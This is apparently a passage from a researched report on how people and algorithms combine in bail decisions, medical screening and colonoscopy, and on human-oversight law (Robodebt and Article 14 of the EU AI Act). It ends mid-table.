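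Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. After a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, these judges jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. This is noise in Kahneman's sense, because the later defendants were no riskier than earlier ones.

Courts can't reliably limit overrides to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. Banning all overrides would prevent the other judges' mistaken ones, but it would also lose what the skilled judges add. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which outside information is useful, such as whether the defendant can afford bail.

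More public pressure does not seem to improve bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted under five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers might learn more that isn't in the algorithm's data, and their overrides might be better.

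### The randomised trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised trial of the PSA, the tool that Mecklenburg County had adopted. In a random half of bail hearings, the lawyers and the court official who made the decision received the PSA's scores, which are based on age and criminal history but not race or gender. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything.

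*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from the trial. The percentages below are based on counts for 1,891 cases in a longer 2024 version of the paper.

| | Official did not see the PSA | Official saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Official set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
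| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Officials who saw the PSA agreed with it more often but used cash bail about as much as before, and their decisions were no more accurate. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also found no benefit in the full trial, which they report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a signature bond when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not. Yet new criminal activity occurred in 28% of all cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

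Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA may have been bad at sorting people by risk in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Second, cash bail may have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented misconduct by at most five defendants in 100.

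The second explanation also limits what we can infer from the trial about the New York simulation. In the simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm decided who went to jail, and people in jail cannot skip court. The PSA in Dane County only influenced who had to post cash bail, and some of those people paid and were released. A tool that changed who was actually in jail might have had a larger effect.

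Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if officials had followed the PSA's recommendation in every case. Because of selective labels, they could calculate only a range for each result, but the ranges were narrow enough to show that following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the officials imposed. Whether the PSA would have been worse overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a wrongful release. The officials' decisions were better if it is at least 1.63 times as bad when the concern is missed court dates, or at least 0.35 times as bad when the concern is violent crime. Below those values, the estimates do not show which was better.

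The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and it too was harsher than the officials. Newer models may do better, but they would still have only a dozen facts about each person.

This seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study, where the algorithm beat most judges. Part of the explanation is that the PSA recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while officials set it in only a quarter. A stricter cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks defendants by risk well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judges and the algorithm at equal release rates. The mid-Atlantic city had also developed and tested its tool on its own defendants, and the tool predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used. So the case for an algorithm depends heavily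 on the tool and on where the court sets the cut-off.

### Are the scores any better than a layperson's guess?

The best-known criticism of the accuracy of risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) gave people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, an average participant about 62%, and the majority vote of 20 participants about 67%. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, whose questionnaire collects 137 items.

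Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. That answers the criticism that the tool is needlessly complex, but a two-item formula still performed as well as the tool. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out that COMPAS had performed better than the individual participants and about as well as the group of 20. A majority vote reduces noise, but no bail court has 20 judges for each case.

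In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms outperformed people on three other datasets. Participants in the original experiment learned after each answer whether it was right. The algorithms' lead was larger when participants got no such feedback, and judges get very little. Dressel and Farid's study is therefore a good reason to doubt that COMPAS is worth its complexity, but it is weak evidence that judges forecast better than a simple score.

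### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

COMPAS was also the subject of a dispute about race. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants in Broward County. But it also found that, among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk disproportionately often, as the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

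Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will be rearrested. Suppose also that, in each group, a tool labels 60% of those who will be rearrested as high-risk, and 75% of the people it labels high-risk are rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high-risk and rearrested | 30 | 12 |
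| Labelled high-risk but not rearrested | 10 | 4 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were labelled high-risk | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

A person in group A who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to get the damaging label. The arithmetic behind this is:

False alarm rate = share identified × (wrong labels ÷ right labels) × (people rearrested ÷ people not rearrested)

The first two terms are the same for both groups, so the false alarm rates must differ whenever the rearrest rates do. An engineer can make the false alarm rates equal, for example by using a higher cut-off for group A, but must then give up equality on one of the other two measures. Human judges face the same constraint, though their error rates are harder to see. People have to choose which kind of fairness matters more. A more accurate algorithm reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it unless its predictions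 are perfect.

The rearrest rates may be misleading. As in the predictive policing example, people in heavily patrolled districts are arrested more often for the same conduct, so the algorithm rates them as riskier. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because past arrests and other inputs can serve as partial proxies for race. Judges read the same arrest records, so removing the algorithm would not remove the problem. Missed court dates are somewhat better to predict because the court records them itself, though they may partly reflect who can get time off work or a ride to the courthouse.

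### What judges want besides a good forecast

A judge may jail someone with a low risk of missing court because of worries about violence or to reduce racial disparities. If judges have such goals, an algorithm that predicts missed court dates better than they do doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this and found that their algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time. Those are two of the most likely goals, but the test didn't cover others, such as keeping a single parent at home.

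Ashesh Rambachan took a more general approach in a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. He tested whether any of a range of possible preferences could explain New York judges' decisions if their forecasts were accurate, rather than assuming what the judges wanted. For at least 20% of judges, no preference in that range could explain their decisions, so they must have been making systematic mistakes about risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because 20% is a minimum, some of the other judges may have made such mistakes too.

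The objection is weaker for bail than for most legal decisions, because the law often restricts bail judges to forecasting. In the mid-Atlantic city, they may consider a defendant's circumstances only to predict misconduct. At sentencing, judges also have to consider what the offender deserves. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied Virginia, where judges receive risk scores at sentencing, and stressed that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score, but many judges see it as a reason for leniency. When they overrule the score for a 19-year-old, they may agree with its forecast and still think a shorter sentence is right.

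## Medical AI: better detection and doctors' loss of skill

Medicine has firmer evidence than the courts on what people gain from an AI agent. Breast screening programmes learn of many of the cancers they miss, because these often cause symptoms before the next appointment, whereas courts cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. There is also some evidence, though much weaker, that doctors who work with an AI agent get worse at working without it.

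### The Swedish breast screening trial

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), though many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial in southwest Sweden called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

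In the study by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to read the image first and switch on the marks at the end.

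Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 women whose scans were double-read without AI. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and about 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The result met the researchers' aim of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse.

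AI support did significantly raise sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, so screening detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the other.

The AI group had 420 diagnosed cancers and the other group had 355, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. The radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance. The rest are either cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening or tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Finding the second kind is called overdiagnosis, and it leads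 to needless treatment.

The types of tumour give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. None of the extra cancers was a low-grade in situ tumour, the type most associated with overdiagnosis, and the AI group had 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, against 6 in the comparison group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. If the AI mostly found cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

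### What a programme without AI forgoes

The trial's results translate into the following figures for a programme that screens 100,000 women.

| Per 100,000 women | Double reading | AI support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 496 | 637 | +141 |
| Interval cancers | 176 | 155 | −21 (not significant) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,940 | 2,090 | +150 (not significant) |
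| Readings by radiologists | 207,500 | 115,500 | −92,000 |

A programme that keeps double reading would thus find about 140 fewer cancers at that screening. The benefit of finding those extra cancers is smaller if some are harmless, and the trial did not measure deaths.

The 44% reduction frees less time than the figure suggests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found that Norwegian radiologists took an average of 41 seconds per reading, though its estimates allow a full minute. At a minute each, 92,000 readings take about 1,530 hours, or 1.2 years of one radiologist's work by the paper's definition of a working year. The 150 extra recalls would take about 150 of those hours. Across Norway, halving the number of readings would free only 4.5% of breast radiologists' working time, because they spend most of it on other tasks. If recalls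 rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, they would take more time than the AI saved. The paper concludes that the main benefit of AI may be better detection.

Other screening programmes have not always found more cancers with AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, found that detection hardly changed when AI sorted the scans (a ratio of 1.02), while recalls fell by 11%. The researchers in those studies set the AI's thresholds to keep detection at its usual level. A programme can therefore choose, to some extent, whether to use AI to find more cancers or to recall fewer healthy women.

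### How radiologists overruled the AI

The radiologists in Sweden often overruled the AI. The software flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Had they recalled the other 400, total recalls would have risen by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues consider this freedom to dismiss the AI's findings important for keeping false alarms low. However, some of the 400 women may have had a cancer that the AI had spotted, and in those cases the radiologists were wrong to overrule it.

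Low scores carry the opposite risk, that radiologists will miss cancers. The trial's designers wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-scoring scans and less inclined to recall women whose scans scored low. This helps when the score is right, but if a scan with cancer scores low, only one radiologist reads it instead of two, and that radiologist expects to find nothing. In a large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent 43% less time on scans that the AI had tagged as normal. The Swedish AI group also had fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram, but that difference may well be chance.

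*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, shows how much a wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

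| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans on which the suggestion was wrong. The test was harsher than real screening, since a product that was wrong on 30% of scans would not stay in use for long. The radiologists also saw the suggestion while they were forming a view, whereas those in Sweden had to read the image before switching on the marks. The Swedish radiologists could still see the risk score from the start, so the safeguard was only partial.

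### Polish endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

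Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how the same doctors perform when the tool is off. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before and after the introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system.

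| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unaided colonoscopies. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

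The last row may matter as much as the fall itself. The detection rate on AI-on days was about 3 points higher than on the AI-off days around them, but 3 points lower than before AI was introduced, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Many randomised trials make only the first comparison. If doctors in those trials also did worse on days without AI than they had before using it, the trials have overstated its benefit.

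The effect was surprising only in its speed, since Bainbridge had described in 1983 how unused skills fade, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had warned of the danger in a 2019 guideline. Three months seems too short for someone with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when they had to search without AI. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues fits this explanation, because endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was helping them. If the problem is attention, it may be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

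### Weaknesses of the Polish study

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, for example, and the four centres used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have hurried.

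The fall was also much larger among women. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose change was well within the range of chance. The women did about a quarter of the later unaided examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The women started with much higher rates, so part of their drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

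It is also unclear how much this harmed patients. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (8, compared with 6 before) despite examining fewer patients, so the growths they missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

In a letter of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued against treating the study as a reason to retreat from AI. They think doctors may have reallocated their effort, for example by searching each frame less closely and taking more care to expose the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials should now establish whether the effect is real.

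### Follow-up studies in Japan and Norway

Two longer studies found no lasting decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the findings reassuring but noted that the study covered a single hospital and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

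In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
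| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a lasting fall as large as the one in Poland.

That does not refute the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose skill while they use AI and regain it after they stop. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss from medical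 AI in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues.

The benefit of AI is also less certain for colonoscopy than for mammography. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, an April 2026 trial at centres with high detection rates, found that AI did not significantly raise the detection rate and that most of the extra adenomas it helped to find were tiny. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths, and doctors who use it remove more harmless polyps.

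### When a person and an AI beat either one alone

Doctors using AI can do better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. The experiments tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

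Adding AI improved people's results when the people outperformed the AI, but adding people made the AI's results worse when the AI outperformed them. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

An invented example suggests why. An AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor diagnoses 80 correctly. Both are right about 74 patients, only the AI about 16, only the doctor about 6, and neither about 4. The doctor sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. If the doctor accepts the AI's diagnosis for 10 of the 16 patients and keeps their own for 5 of the 6, the total is 74 + 10 + 5 = 89 correct diagnoses. That is nine more than the doctor alone and one fewer than the AI alone. To do better than the AI, the doctor must fix more of its errors than they add by rejecting its correct answers, which is hard for someone who is worse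 at the task.

If the doctor instead gets 90 patients right and the AI 80, only the doctor is right about 16 patients and only the AI is right about 6. A doctor who keeps their own answer for 15 of the 16 and accepts the AI's for 3 of the 6 gets 92 right, more than either gets alone. The doctor has the final say and is now the more accurate of the two, so there are fewer cases in which overruling the AI would be a mistake.

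AI has improved since most of those experiments, so people are now more often the weaker partner. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor to the meta-analysis that uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the data, estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations. This is only weak evidence that the shortfall has grown, because the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap.

The Swedish screening trial, MASAI, could not test whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group's scans were read by AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that included this comparison. AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist plus AI detected 104% as many. The MASAI procedure may have done well because it directed the radiologists' effort to the scans most likely to show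 cancer, as well as giving them advice.

### Language models in the clinic

Where doctors are scarce, the alternative to AI is often a clinician with less training and nobody to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied this situation at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. A tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the clinician's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant the clinician should review a possible serious mistake before continuing, but the clinician still made every decision.

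The study covered 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without AI Consult, and independent doctors reviewed a random sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. If these figures are right, a similar clinic without such a tool makes many errors that it could prevent.

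One reason for caution is that OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study. Another is that the reviewers judged written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were about as likely as other patients to report feeling better afterwards, though most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Clinicians ignored many red signals at first, and the benefit appeared only after Penda coached them to respond.

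The Kenyan clinicians seem to have learned from the tool. As the study went on, it raised fewer red signals about their first drafts, which suggests they had begun to avoid the mistakes it used to catch. This is the opposite of what Budzyń and colleagues found. One possible reason is that AI Consult gave feedback on work the clinician had already done, whereas the colonoscopy software searches at the same time as the doctor.

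Randomised trials with written cases show that the benefit of a model depends heavily on how people use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 US doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 mostly kept to their own opinions, even though it was better at diagnosing these cases.

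Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half saw model answers with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw answers without errors, so the course evidently did not fully protect them from relying on wrong answers.

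Patients who consult a model without a doctor may do poorly even when the model performs well on its own. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. When the models received the full scenario, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. The people using models did poorly partly because they left out details the model needed. All three trials used models from 2023 or 2024, and a newer model might ask for the missing details.

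### How hospitals can keep doctors' skills

A hospital that uses AI every day still needs doctors who can work without it. In the Swedish trial, software failures left 342 scans (about one in 155) without an AI score, and radiologists read them in the usual way. Doctors also need their own skill to recognise when the AI is wrong.

The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it, as do Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov in the same exchange of letters, particularly for trainees. The evidence for it is poor. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. The Japanese hospital had AI in only half its rooms and saw no decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided practice, so nobody knows how much doctors need.

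Such practice can also put patients at risk. If a screening programme like the Swedish one read one scan in ten without AI, it would find about 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 women at that screening. Radiologists could instead practise on old scans with known outcomes, which would take time but put no patient at risk. The risk is probably lower when experienced endoscopists practise without AI, since AI did not significantly raise their detection in Norway.

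Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, because a combined average can hide a decline in unaided work. But audits of individual doctors would be slow. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, an auditor needs about 800 colonoscopies from each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 in the three months before they started using AI, so one doctor would need almost five years per period. Hospitals can realistically monitor whole departments, or test individuals on recorded cases.

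A less demanding measure is to have doctors commit to their own opinion before they see the AI's. The Swedish trial did this with the AI's marks on the image, and AI Consult did something similar by responding to a clinician's draft. Both studies had good results, but neither tested the effect of this order separately. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues mention behavioural research suggesting that such prompts can restore critical thinking.

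Trainees may need different rules, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. The little evidence available is somewhat encouraging. In Norway, inexperienced doctors gained the most from AI and were no worse after it was removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors who had trained without it, but the study included only six people. A hospital about to buy such a system could learn more by introducing it one department at a time, in random order, and recording doctors' unaided performance, starting before the first installation.

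## Laws that require a human overseer

In the Swedish breast screening trial, at least one radiologist read every scan and could dismiss anything the AI had flagged. In 2015, by contrast, Australia's Department of Human Services replaced most of its officials' manual checks for benefit overpayments with a program that raised the debts itself. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran until 2019 and ended with refunds to about 381,000 people. The European Union has tried to prevent such failures by requiring a human overseer for many automated systems, but there is a good deal of evidence that overseers often can't do what such laws require.

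### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone without work gets help that same fortnight. The tax office knows only what an employer paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt spread that sum evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the department then invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded the money back if they failed to.

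Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Robodebt divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings Robodebt assigns | A$500 | A$500 |
| False overpayment per fortnight | None, as the person claimed nothing | A$244 |

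The A$244 comes from the income test. Klapdor, in *Raising the allowance income free area*, gives the rates for 2013. The first A$62 of earnings left the benefit untouched, each dollar from there to A$250 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents:

False overpayment = 0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (500 − 250) = A$244 per fortnight

Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$3,172, although the person owes nothing, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty. Averaging also understates the person's income in the months they worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt because they received no benefit in those months.

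The example is close to the case of Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months, then claimed a student benefit, and later challenged Robodebt in court. Such histories were normal among the people Robodebt targeted. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the royal commission into the scheme, reported on the blog Austaxpolicy that at most a tenth of recipients with earnings, and below 3% of the young people among them, had a stable income over the year.

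Robodebt applied a simple rule and did not learn from data. Anyone with a calculator and the tax records could have reproduced its results. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission called it "extremely rigid" and noted that the rules would stay in place until a person changed them.

### What the officials had been doing

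Officials compared tax records with benefit records long before Robodebt. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), they used to pick the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy became enough to establish a debt unless the person could disprove it.

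Automation appealed to the department because it wanted to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken officials about 43 years at the old pace. The forecast savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Many had moved house since the years under review, and some no longer had payslips, which the department's website had told them to keep for only six months. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

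This harm was easier to foresee than the flash crash. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. Robodebt was therefore unintended only in a limited sense, because some officials knew of the flaw, though the ministers who approved the budget measure may not have understood it.

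Withdrawing the program would have cost the public little. The commission thought the manual reviews had probably already recovered most of the money, because officials had started with the largest discrepancies. Nobody knows how many of the later debts were worth the cost of collecting. The useful part of the automation was matching records, which could have continued to flag files for officials to check.

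### The overseers outside the department

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an outside inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017, after newspapers published many stories of false debts. Officials gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of the 2014 legal advice, and the Ombudsman concluded in a report that April that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

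Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could contest a debt, ruled that averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, so the members could decide every case correctly without changing the faulty rule. The department could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

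Two Federal Court cases ended the practice in 2019. The government refunded A$746 million and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion of debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it also paid people about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, while the budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. It also reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives.

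The royal commission concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues during preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

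Two of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are about automated decisions. They call on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body with the power to monitor and audit it, but neither requires an official to approve each decision. Under these recommendations, people should have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works. Departments should also make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could have found the error in Robodebt's rule in minutes if they had seen it.

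### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies more on individual overseers. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems intended for one of eight listed areas, which include education, hiring, justice and access to public benefits. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organisation that deploys it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

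- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

These abilities match the definition of human oversight fairly closely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so an overseer who watches a thousand automatic decisions and can stop the system may satisfy it.

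The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, although these authorities are among the most likely to use the technology.

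The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, 100 of them false, and each reviewer confirms 20% of the false matches and rejects 10% of the true ones.

| | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 810 |
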